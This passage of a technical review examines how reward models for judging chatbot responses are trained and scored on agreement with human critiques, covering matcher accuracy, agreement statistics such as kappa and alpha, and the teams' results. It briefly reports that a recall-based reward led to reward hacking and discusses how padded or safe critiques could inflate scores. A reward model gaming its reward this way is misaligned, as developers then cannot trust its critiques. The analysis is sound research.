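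Limiting the number of points partly helps. When every critique has five points, PADDED cannot list ten, and PARAPHRASE has room for two true additions. But when the responses have many faults, a critique may have to leave some out. Wang and colleagues apply the limit only in evaluation, so their training method relies on the order of the list instead.

The matcher can treat true and false additions differently only if it checks them against the responses. R-Align makes this partly possible. Its matcher can read the responses and is instructed to reject a critique that invents reasons, so PADDED would pass if its extra remarks were true and might fail if they were false. But checking an unmatched point means judging a criticism without a human critique to compare it with, and weaker language models did this badly in the Qwen-Character team's test.

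### Tests against human judgement

Wang and colleagues of the Qwen-Character team used their 49 hand-labelled critiques to choose between several versions of the procedure. A critique was labelled correct if it accurately identified issues in the responses. The table shows how often three language models predicted the label using each of three methods. They judged the critique directly, compared all its points with the human critique, or compared only its core points.

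| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement, no human critique | 73.47% | 48.98% | 26.53% |
| All points, F1 | 85.71% | 77.55% | 75.51% |
| All points, recall | 93.88% | 81.63% | 75.51% |
| All points, precision | 79.59% | 73.47% | 77.55% |
| Core points, F1 | 91.84% | 85.71% | 73.47% |
| Core points, recall | 91.84% | 85.71% | 73.47% |
| Core points, precision | 89.80% | 81.63% | 75.51% |

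The researchers chose core-point F1 with GPT-5 mini. This combination was right about 42 of the 49 critiques (85.71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate but cost more than seven times as much per token. Recall over all points gave the best single result, but they avoided recall because it had led to reward hacking in training.

GPT-5 mini got 18 more answers right when it had a human critique, a gain that is unlikely to be luck. Even if the two methods' errors overlapped in the least favorable way, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 500 tests. The gain was also large for GPT-4o mini but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from the human critique. All three models are old, and current ones may be considerably better at judging a critique directly.

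The evidence for counting only core points is much weaker. Core-point F1 was correct on four more critiques than all-point F1 with GPT-5 mini, and on one fewer with GPT-4o mini. The two sets of instructions also hardly differ. The instructions for "all" points still define an argument as a reason that could decide the choice by itself, and still reduce the human critique to one point if it mentions a fatal error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether minor points should count.

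GPT-4o mini's score of 26.53% is odd because random guessing would very rarely do so badly. One explanation is that the researchers had labelled most of the critiques as flawed and the model approved nearly all of them. If so, a program that rejected every critique would be right about 73% of the time, which is about the bottom of the confidence interval for the chosen method. The researchers did not report how many critiques they labelled as correct, so the chosen method's 85.71% may be less impressive than it seems.

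Lai and colleagues tested the matching step on 53 cases from HelpSteer3 in which Qwen3-14B had chosen the right response. People judged whether its critique in each case was consistent with the reference critique. Gemini 3 Pro did the same task, and its classifications across the cases had an F1 of 0.90 against the human answers. In the main evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro judged 60% of Qwen3-14B's critiques on HelpSteer3 consistent with the reference when Qwen3-14B had chosen the right response. At that proportion, a matcher that approved every critique would have an F1 of 0.75, so 0.90 is good but not as close to perfect as it sounds.

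Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive for training, where the matcher has to judge every output. The researchers compared the verdicts of four open models with Gemini's and chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to replace it. On HelpSteer3, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest F1 at 83.5, followed by Qwen3-14B at 81.2, Qwen3-32B at 78.4 and Qwen3-8B at 76.4. These scores treat Gemini's verdicts as correct, even when they are wrong. The researchers did not compare GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts with human ones, although it supplied the training rewards.

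### Agreement between matchers

Rationale consistency has a larger benchmark but less evidence that its matches are right. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Atomic from 250 examples in each of four areas: code, science and engineering, general requests, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split the human critiques into points, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points because they considered shorter and longer lists a sign of poor feedback. The final 1,000 examples average 4.37 points each. The researchers read 93 randomly chosen cases and found that the points faithfully represented the annotators' critiques.

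With Qwen3-235B as the matcher, the best models score about 0.4 on this benchmark, equivalent to fewer than two complete human points per example. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how bad this is. The reference list combines the comments of several annotators, who may each have noticed different things, so a competent person working alone would probably also score well below 1.

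The researchers repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, to see whether the scores depended on the matcher. The two sets of scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean one set predicts the other perfectly) and a typical difference of 0.006. They concluded that matching is fairly easy and that even a weaker model can do it well.

A different matcher gives nearly the same averages, which shows that the measure is reliable but not that it is valid, meaning that matched points express the same judgement. Suppose both matchers accepted "B misreports the study" as a full match for "B gets the sample size wrong". They would agree perfectly, but both would be too lenient. Language models learn from similar text, so they may well share such errors. Validity could be tested by having people match the same points and comparing their pairs with the matcher's,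 as Lai and colleagues did for 53 critiques. The comparison should also correct for matches expected by chance, as the reliability statistics kappa and alpha do.

The evidence of reliability is for whole models, but GRPO compares single critiques. If the researchers used all 1,000 examples, a typical difference of 0.006 between averages is compatible with random differences of about 0.19 on individual critiques, which could easily change the order of the critiques. The matcher in training was a third, smaller model, Qwen3-30B, which the comparison did not include.

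A second benchmark tested whether the results carry over to other annotators and tasks. CW-Atomic contains 207 pairs of creative texts, such as film reviews and popular science articles. Three annotators judged each of 350 initial pairs, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Models ranked similarly on CW-Atomic and HelpSteer3-Atomic, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. This is modest evidence that the score is valid, since it seems to reflect something general about a model's critiques. That could still be something other than agreement, such as a tendency to write specific criticisms, which are more likely to match any list of specific faults.

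### The same critiques under two formulas

The choice of formula can affect the level of the scores far more than the choice of matcher. Li and colleagues scored reward models in two ways, both with GPT-5.5 as the matcher. The first splits critiques into all their individual claims, gives partial credit for each match and calculates F1. The second uses RM-NLHF's core-point F1 and reports how many correct verdicts have a score above 0.5.

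The two methods can give very different pictures of how closely a model agrees with people. For the EnGRICH model based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average F1 over all claims was only 19.4 out of 100, but by the core-point test, 82.9% of its correct verdicts had a critique that agreed sufficiently with the human one. The two figures cover slightly different sets of examples, but that cannot explain most of the gap. The all-claims method counts vague praise and repeated claims as extra machine points, while the core-point method reduces both critiques to a few decisive reasons before comparing them.

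The two methods did agree on which models were better. Li and colleagues trained five versions of EnGRICH, four of them with one component removed, and both methods ranked the five in the same order. The full version came first, and the version without a process reward came last, scoring 15.0 by the detailed method and 74.2% by the core-point test. Both methods also gave the same order for five versions based on the smaller Qwen3-4B. As with the two matchers, these are comparisons of averages, not of single critiques.

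## Reliability statistics from qualitative coding

Social scientists who analyse interviews measured agreement about free text long before anyone trained a reward model on critiques. Their statistics correct for the agreement two readers would reach by chance, which can be very high when most pairs of critique points don't match. These statistics work well for checking matchers and annotators, but poorly as a reward for a single critique.

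### Coding as a form of matching

In qualitative coding, researchers read interviews, field notes or documents and label passages with codes, each defined in a codebook. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes a project with 101 interviews at think tanks and government research units. Most transcripts ran to 20 or 30 pages, and the researchers used 60 codes for themes such as why an organization had changed.

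Researchers who draw conclusions from such codes should show that the codes depend on the text and not on who read it. To check this, a second person codes some of the same passages, and the researchers compare the results. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter, defines reliability as the consistency with which coders assign passages to the same categories.

A matcher does a simple kind of coding. It takes pairs of critique points, one from each critique, and codes each pair as "match" or "no match". Checking a matcher against a person is therefore the same problem as checking one coder against another.

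### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same label. It is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that two people who choose at random between two codes will agree on half of the items, and with three codes they will agree on a third. Chance agreement is higher when one code is much more common than the others.

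In point-by-point matching, one code usually is. PADDED has ten points and the human critique has three, which makes 30 possible pairs. Only three of them match, so the right answer is "no match" 90% of the time. Suppose two coders label 200 pairs of this kind:

| | Coder 2: match | Coder 2: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: match | 5 | 15 |
| Coder 1: no match | 15 | 165 |

The coders agree on 170 pairs, or 85%. Each of them chose "no match" for 90% of the pairs. If they had answered at random with those frequencies, both would have chosen "no match" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs and "match" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

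kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The low value is fair because Coder 2 accepted only 5 of the 20 pairs that Coder 1 called matches. A reward computed from Coder 1's matches would bear little relation to one computed from Coder 2's.

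Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the coders' labels. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.15 and the expected disagreement is 0.18, so alpha is also 0.17.

Alpha works with any number of coders, with missing labels and with degrees of disagreement. For a matcher that scores in quarter-point steps, researchers can use the squared difference between two scores as the distance function. Scores of 0.75 and 1 then have a distance of 0.0625, while scores of 0 and 1 have a distance of 1. But Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance functions produce different alphas from the same labels, which makes the values hard to compare between studies.

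To estimate chance agreement, kappa uses each coder's own label frequencies, whereas alpha pools them. If one coder is more lenient than another, alpha counts the whole difference as unreliability and kappa counts only part of it. The effect is usually small. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with 70% agreement, kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is 0.341. They recommend the pooled approach for finding out whether other coders could reproduce the labels, which developers need to know if they test with one matcher and train with a cheaper one.

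### The prevalence paradox

Coders can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa when one label is very common, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, an interview study, two coders reached 97.85% agreement with a kappa of only 0.41, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) complained in *The Kappa Statistic* that computational linguists had largely neglected this effect, known as prevalence.

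In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) considers such low values a defect. In Gwet's example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both answer yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so they agree on 94.4%. Scott's pi is nevertheless −0.03, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance.

Gwet blames the way these statistics estimate chance, which treats every label as a possible guess. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess only when they don't know the answer, and that they are right the rest of the time. Frequent guessing would spread the labels evenly over both categories, so a lopsided distribution suggests that the raters seldom guessed. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but changes the estimate of chance agreement. For two categories it is

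chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. In the matching example p is 0.1, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.82. The same 200 judgements therefore get 0.17 from kappa and 0.82 from AC1.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They take reliability to mean the ability to tell categories apart, and coders who use one label almost all the time can agree without distinguishing the categories. They show that when one label is rare and both coders use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's uses of that label that the other coder matches. Gwet's two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, so their labels contain no evidence that they could recognize such a person.

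For matchers, a simple test favors kappa. Suppose a program that answers "no match" to everything replaces Coder 2.

| Statistic | Two coders | Coder 1 and the program |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Gwet's AC1 goes up when a program that never reads the critiques takes over the labeling. Gwet assumed that lopsided labels reflect certainty, but the program's labels are lopsided because it gives a default answer.

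In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on scientific papers and to match its comments with those of peer reviewers. To test the matching, three of the researchers labelled 12,035 pairs of comments without seeing GPT-4's answers. They found 780 matches. GPT-4 found 685 of these, and also matched 197 pairs that the researchers labelled as non-matches. That is 97.6% agreement, but a program that always answered "no match" would have reached 93.5%. Kappa is 0.81, which is good and close to the reported F1 of 0.82. AC1 is 0.97 for GPT-4 and would be 0.93 for the program, so it separates a good matcher from a useless one by only 0.04, compared with 0.81 for kappa, which is 0 for the program.

 

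Gwet is right that kappa depends on more than the coders' skill. GPT-4 recognized 88% of the true matches and correctly rejected 98.2% of the other pairs. At those error rates, kappa would be 0.86 if half of the pairs matched and 0.48 if only 1% did. A kappa from short critiques is therefore not comparable with one from long lists of points, where matches are rarer. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, as Liang and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

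### When coders divide the text differently

Two coders can compare labels only if they have labelled the same passages. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* calls the choice of units a fundamental problem for free-flowing text, because people don't speak in tidy units. In the think-tank interviews, one coder would label a single paragraph while the other included the two or three paragraphs before it as context.

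Campbell and colleagues made the coders' labels comparable by having the lead researcher mark and code the passages, delete the codes but leave the brackets, and give the text to an assistant to code. This also removed disagreement about which passages to mark from the measurement. The rationale-consistency benchmark has the same limitation. GPT-5 split the human critiques once, in advance, and both matchers worked from its lists, so their near-perfect agreement doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the splitting.

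Recall can depend heavily on how a person splits the human critique into points. One person might split the critique of the drug-study summaries into three points, and another into two, because the remarks about sample size describe a single contrast. A machine critique that mentioned only the length would have a recall of 1/3 under the first split and 1/2 under the second.

Two statistics measure whether coders mark the same units. Krippendorff's unitizing alpha treats the text as a line and compares where the coders' segments begin and end. For two overlapping segments, the disagreement is the squared distance between their starting points plus the squared distance between their end points. Gamma, by Mathet and colleagues, matches the coders' segments in the way that gives the lowest total disagreement, counting differences in both position and label. It then compares this total with the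 total for randomly generated annotations. A companion measure, gamma-cat, estimates how well the coders would have agreed on the labels if they had been given the segments beforehand.

Both measures require a shared text. They can show whether GPT-5 and a person split the same human critique in the same way, but they can't compare a human critique with a machine critique, because positions in one text don't correspond to positions in the other. They can also give weight to differences that don't matter. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* notes that some software treats two passages as different when the only difference is an extra punctuation mark.

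Counting errors is simpler for critique points. Two members of Liang's team checked the comments that GPT-4 had extracted from 639 reviews. They counted 2,634 correct comments, 110 that GPT-4 had missed and 63 that it had wrongly extracted or split, for an F1 of 0.97. Splitting therefore caused less error than matching.

### Passages with several codes

A passage can carry several codes at once, just as a critique can make several points. Ordinary kappa treats each combination as a separate label, so "accuracy and length" is as different from "accuracy" as it is from "tone". Passonneau, in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a distance between sets that gives credit for partial overlap:

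MASI distance = 1 − J × M

J is the Jaccard index, the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either. M depends on how the sets are related:

| Relation between the two sets | M |
|---|---|
| Identical | 1 |
| One contains the other | 2/3 |
| They overlap, but each has a code the other lacks | 1/3 |
| Nothing in common | 0 |

M is higher when coders differ only in how much they included than when they chose conflicting codes. Researchers can use the MASI distance in the formula for alpha. Passonneau tried it on summary content units, which are pieces of content used to evaluate new summaries, much as critique points are used to evaluate critiques.

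The codes have to be specific enough to distinguish critiques that mention the same aspects but make different claims about them. If the codes record only the aspect, REVERSAL and the human critique both have the set "accuracy, length", and the distance between them is 0. If each code also records the response and the direction, the two sets have no codes in common and the distance is 1.

MASI penalizes additions more than F1 does. When PARAPHRASE also includes the true criticism in NEW POINT, J is 3/4 and M is 2/3, so the similarity is 0.5, while F1 is 0.86. For PADDED, the similarity is 0.2 and F1 is 0.46. MASI suits coders who should apply every relevant code, but it would train a model even more strongly to leave out true points that the annotator missed.

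Campbell and colleagues used a simpler method. For each code, they divided the number of passages where both coders applied it by the number where at least one did. If at least one coder applied the code "change" to 20 passages and both applied it to 15 of them, reliability was 75%. Because this method ignores passages that neither coder labelled, a rare code can't inflate the result. In the matching example it would give 5/35, or 14%. Campbell and colleagues rejected alpha partly because they mistakenly believed it assumes that all codes are equally likely. Alpha estimates the frequencies from the coders' labels, while an older coefficient called S assumes they are equal.

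### How much agreement is enough

The conventional thresholds differ widely, and Artstein and Poesio call choosing one "little more than a black art". On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which is popular in medicine, a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial". Computational linguists mostly follow Krippendorff's stricter advice from 1980 to treat values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as grounds for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

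A high threshold can also make the codes worse, because the easiest way to raise agreement is to merge codes that people confuse. A matcher that ignored the evidence behind each judgement would be easier to agree with, but it would accept NEW POINT as a match for the sample-size error. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, handled this by requiring a kappa of 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for its 220 detailed ones.

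Small samples make any threshold hard to apply. If two coders agree on 90% of 50 items and each uses two labels equally often, kappa is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97. The Qwen-Character team and Lai et al. both checked their matchers against hand-labelled sets of about this size.

Agreement also means little if the coders have talked to each other. Campbell and colleagues' coders reached 54% agreement working alone and 96% after discussing their differences. The assistant gave way in 69% of the disagreements they resolved, though the researchers didn't think deference was a serious problem. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, say data from coders who conferred can't be used to measure whether others could reproduce the codes. The HelpSteer3 annotators worked independently, but NVIDIA then kept the annotations with the closest scores. Agreement between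 the published critiques may therefore be higher than agreement between annotators in general.

A high kappa does not guarantee good training data. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from noisy labels when the coders' disagreements followed no pattern. Even highly reproducible labels caused problems when the few disagreements had a pattern the model could learn. An audit should therefore cover both how many pairs a matcher gets wrong and what kind they are, such as reversed judgements or vague remarks.

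### The case against seeking agreement

Some qualitative researchers think agreement is the wrong aim. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke distinguish three approaches to thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in texts. "Coding reliability" approaches use a fixed codebook, several coders and an agreement statistic. "Codebook" approaches usually omit the statistic. In the "reflexive" approach, which Braun and Clarke developed, researchers use no fixed codes and treat their own experience as a resource.

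Braun and Clarke give the example of a researcher who studied foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong and drew on memories of hiring such workers, and of being a junior nurse, to consider what the interviewees had left unsaid. A second researcher with a different background would notice other things, and neither would be wrong. Braun and Clarke describe demonstrating coding reliability in such work as "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

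*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) replies that testing agreement has practical benefits, such as making the analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* makes a narrower recommendation, to use the statistics when outsiders should be able to replicate the coding, which matters most when the results affect people directly, as in choosing the outcomes for a clinical trial. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Braun and Clarke object to applying one standard to every approach and accept that testing agreement suits some of them.

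A matcher should be replicable, because the reward for a critique shouldn't depend on which program calculated it. But a critique of a short story is partly an interpretation, so two annotators can give different reasons without either making a mistake. Rewarding a machine for matching one of them would mostly teach it that person's taste. When annotators disagree about a sample size, however, at least one has missed something. Developers should therefore measure agreement between annotators separately for each type of task before deciding how much weight to give the process reward.

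### Why kappa makes a poor reward

Machine critiques can't be rewarded by their kappa with human critiques, because computing kappa requires counting the items that neither coder marked. Here the coders would be the two critics, and the items would be all the points that someone could make about the responses. Nobody knows how many such points there are, so nobody can count the ones that both critics left out.

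Kappa depends heavily on the number of points the critics could have made. Suppose a machine critique makes the human's three points and one more. If only five points were possible, both critics left out one, and kappa is 0.55. If 50 were possible, both left out 46, and kappa is 0.85. As the number of possible points grows, kappa approaches F1, which is 0.86 here and doesn't depend on that number. For a single critique, F1 is therefore about as good as kappa and much easier to calculate.

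Correcting for chance would often make no difference to training, because GRPO's advantages don't change when every critique in a group gets the same correction. Chance correction is useful for judging a large set of matches, where the label frequencies are known and a developer has to decide whether to trust the matcher.

### A floor and a ceiling from peer review

An average agreement score means little without a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is the score for critiques unrelated to the responses, and the ceiling is the score for one person's critiques against another's. Liang and colleagues measured both for reviews of scientific papers.

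The researchers collected reviews of 3,096 papers in 15 Nature family journals and of 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. GPT-4 read up to about 6,500 tokens of each paper and commented on it. It then extracted the criticisms from its own comments and from the human reviews, and matched the two sets. Its matching was too lenient at first, so the researchers had it rate the similarity of each match from 5 to 10 and kept only those rated 7 or higher.

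"Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?" mainly uses the hit rate, the share of one reviewer's criticisms that match a criticism by another. When comparing two human reviewers, it uses only as many of the first reviewer's comments as GPT-4 made on the same paper, so that neither GPT-4 nor the human has an advantage from making more comments. As a lower baseline, it compares each human review with GPT-4's comments on a different paper.

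| Comparison | Nature family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4 and a human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| GPT-4 on a different paper and a human reviewer | 0.43% | 3.91% |

Experts who review the same paper share only about three criticisms in ten, so a machine critic with a hit rate of 30% agrees with a reviewer about as often as another reviewer does.

The shuffled control rules out that GPT-4 scored well by writing comments that fit any paper. It also shows that point matching detects content much better than BERTScore does. Reviews of the wrong paper lost only about two points of BERTScore out of 84, whereas their hit rate fell by 90% or more. For the Nature papers, the researchers chose the other paper from the same journal and subject category. At ICLR they chose any paper from the same year, yet the control score was higher, perhaps because machine-learning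 papers attract more standard complaints, such as requests for more datasets. For critiques of chatbot responses, a stricter control would use a critique of two other responses to the same prompt.

The agreement between human reviewers is a reference level that a machine can exceed. Suppose every reviewer makes the same obvious criticism and three that nobody else makes. Two reviewers then have a hit rate of 25%, but a machine that makes only the obvious criticism has a hit rate of 100%. GPT-4 favored common criticisms. In the Nature data, it made 11.39% of the criticisms that one reviewer had raised, 20.67% of those that two had raised and 31.67% of those that three or more had raised. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 finds the major problems, but it could also mean that GPT-4 finds the easy ones. A model that scores far above the human level may have learned to make only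 safe criticisms.

GPT-4 and human reviewers can also have similar hit rates while focusing on different things. On the ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as people did, but people were 10.69 times as likely to comment on its novelty. They were also 6.71 times as likely to ask for more ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Criticisms that only GPT-4 made may still be valid. In a separate survey of 308 researchers who received its comments on their own papers, 65.3% thought it raised at least some points that people had overlooked or underemphasized.

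The ceiling on agreement depends on the quality of the work under review. Two human reviewers had a hit rate of 43.80% on rejected ICLR papers but 23.54% on those chosen for oral presentation. GPT-4's hit rate with a human reviewer fell from 47.09% to 30.63% between the same two groups. Bad papers probably have more obvious faults. If the same is true of chatbot responses, agreement scores will fall as the responses improve, even if the critiques are just as good.

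These results have two weaknesses. GPT-4 was both critic and matcher, so it may have recognized its own phrasing more readily than a person's. It also presumably read the published versions of the Nature papers, after the authors had addressed many of the reviewers' criticisms, which would have lowered its hit rate. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the figures for human reviewers are now the more useful part of the study.

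Disagreement among human labelers also limits how well the matcher itself can be evaluated. Liang and colleagues had three people label 800 pairs of comments, half of which GPT-4 had matched, and any two of them agreed on 89.8%. GPT-4's error rates imply that it would agree with a person on about 88% of such a sample, so a better matcher would have been hard to detect with these labels.

A fair ceiling also requires scoring people and machines against the same reference. When Liang and colleagues counted a match with any of a paper's reviewers rather than a single reviewer, GPT-4's hit rate rose from 30.85% to 57.55% for the Nature papers and from 39.23% to 77.18% for ICLR. The rationale-consistency benchmark merges several annotators' comments, so comparing a model's score of about 0.4 with the agreement between two individuals would be misleading. Since most HelpSteer3 pairs have three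 critiques, developers could set one aside, merge the other two, and score both the held-out critique and the machine's critique against the merged version.

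## Whether rewarding agreement with humans improves reward models

Four teams report that a reward model picks the better response more often when its training also rewards agreement with reference critiques. The reported gains over an outcome reward alone range from almost nothing to about six percentage points. But when one of the teams retrained two of the rival methods under its own conditions, neither clearly beat the outcome reward.

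### Combining the two rewards

When a verdict is right, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH add the process reward to the outcome reward, while rationale consistency and R-Align in effect multiply the two. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains two wrong verdicts and six right ones, and only three of the right verdicts have critiques that match the reference. A matching critique gets a process reward of 1, which is weighted by 0.5 if the rewards are added.

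| Output | Reward, added | Advantage | Reward, multiplied | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Right verdict, no match | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Right verdict, match | 1.5 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.29 |

Multiplying the rewards makes the critique count for more, but it gives a critique like NEW POINT the same advantage as one with a wrong verdict. If none of the critiques with right verdicts match the human critique, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding the rewards is safer when human critiques leave a lot out.

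### Rewards for pairs without a human critique

Wang and colleagues of the Qwen-Character team trained RM-NLHF on 164,000 pairs of responses, most of which had only a preference label. For those pairs they used an auxiliary model, MetaRM, which reads the prompt, the two responses and the machine critique, and predicts the total reward. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the team can calculate the real reward. On the other pairs a right verdict earns

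reward = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

so a prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3 and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

The critiques change as the reward model learns, so the team updates MetaRM on fresh HelpSteer3 critiques at every step. A version without these updates started out about as accurate, measured by agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's similarity scores, but got steadily worse during training. The updated version did about as well as using human critiques for all the data, though the team warns that this may not hold for unfamiliar data. The extra scoring made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for the 32-billion one.

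The team also tried giving the process reward only where a human critique existed. This did worse than giving no process reward at all, which they attribute to the inconsistency between the two kinds of data. Li and colleagues got a better result in a similar test with EnGRICH. When the label-only pairs had no process supervision, the average score was 1.3 points above outcome-only training for one base model and about equal to it for the other.

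EnGRICH's equivalent of MetaRM, called MetaCritic, consists of the model that lists key points and the one that labels them. Li and colleagues first had Qwen3.7-Max, a large Alibaba model, turn 12,000 human critiques into lists, and they trained the list writer on these. The list writer then keeps learning alongside the reward model, and its own reward depends on how its list ranks the eight critiques in a group:

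list reward = average of log σ(qᵢ − qⱼ)

The average covers every pair in which critique i should rank above critique j, where q is a critique's Keypoint-F1 and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the list gives 0.8 to the better critique and 0.4 to the worse one, the term is −0.51, and swapping the scores lowers it to −0.91.

Critiques with right verdicts should always rank above those with wrong ones. For the 12,000 pairs with a human critique, Li and colleagues also rank critiques with equally good verdicts by how well they match the human's points. For the other 48,000 pairs, only the verdicts count, so the list writer earns reward for points that separate right verdicts from wrong ones, whether or not a person would have made them.

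EnGRICH also includes a step for groups in which all eight verdicts are wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. The reward model revises one of its critiques using the labelled list, but without being told the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original.

### The teams' own results

Each team compared its method with a model trained on the outcome reward alone. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices, or the benchmark's closest equivalent. Each team used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

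| Method and base model | Tests | Outcome reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Rationale consistency, Qwen3-14B | 2 | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Rationale consistency, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | 3 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | 7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH, Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

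The figure of 63.4 for RM-NLHF differs from the published average of 0.6481 because the seven scores printed beside that average have a mean of 0.634. The gain over 0.6158 is therefore 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The model improved on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. When the team gave the process reward even for wrong verdicts, the average was 0.628, so withholding it in those cases seems to help a little. In the run that rewarded wrong verdicts, agreement with the human critiques also stagnated or fell late in training.

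Wang and colleagues report the largest gains in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where they trained on HelpSteer3. Most of the improvement was on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Accuracy there rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. On RM-Bench the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. The researchers think that an outcome reward doesn't teach a model to check whether code works. In line with this, the larger model's accuracy on JudgeBench's code questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but the smaller model gained only 4.8 points.

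Lai and colleagues trained R-Align with Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely improved, and most of the larger model's gain came from one test, RewardBench 2, where its accuracy rose from 88.1% to 92.0%. R-Align is also the weakest evidence that human critiques in particular help, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote many of its references without using human critiques. Some of the benefit may come from teaching a small model the reasoning of a much stronger one.

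EnGRICH differs from its baseline in several ways, so its full gain doesn't isolate the effect of the process reward. Li and colleagues retrained it after removing only that reward. The average fell to 66.9 for Qwen3-4B and 68.2 for Gemma 3, so the process reward contributed about 2.3 and 2.2 points, respectively.

In another test, Li and colleagues froze the list writer after it had learned from the human critiques. The averages were 66.2 and 66.7, one 0.3 points above outcome-only training and the other 0.8 below it. Points learned from human critiques therefore did little for accuracy until the list writer had also learned, from the preference labels, which points predict the right verdict. Human critiques still matter to the full method, since performance rose as their number increased from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, but the full gain can't be credited to agreement with people.

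### When a rival team repeated the methods

Li and colleagues also trained their two base models with RM-NLHF and with the rationale-consistency reward.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Copying human critiques and verdicts | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome reward | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

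Given the size of the seven test sets, chance alone could move one of these averages by about half a point, so RM-NLHF performs about as well as the outcome reward. Rationale consistency performs about as well on one model and perhaps slightly worse on the other. These results conflict with the gains of 1.9 to 6.1 points reported in the original papers.

The amount of data explains part of the conflict. The rationale-consistency reward needs a human critique for every pair, so Li and colleagues trained that version on only 12,000 pairs, while the outcome-only version had all 60,000. The rationale-consistency version reached almost the same score with a fifth of the data, which could even count in its favor. A fair test would train an outcome-only model on the same 12,000 pairs. This explanation doesn't apply to RM-NLHF, which had all 60,000 pairs in the comparison, although the original team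 used 164,000.

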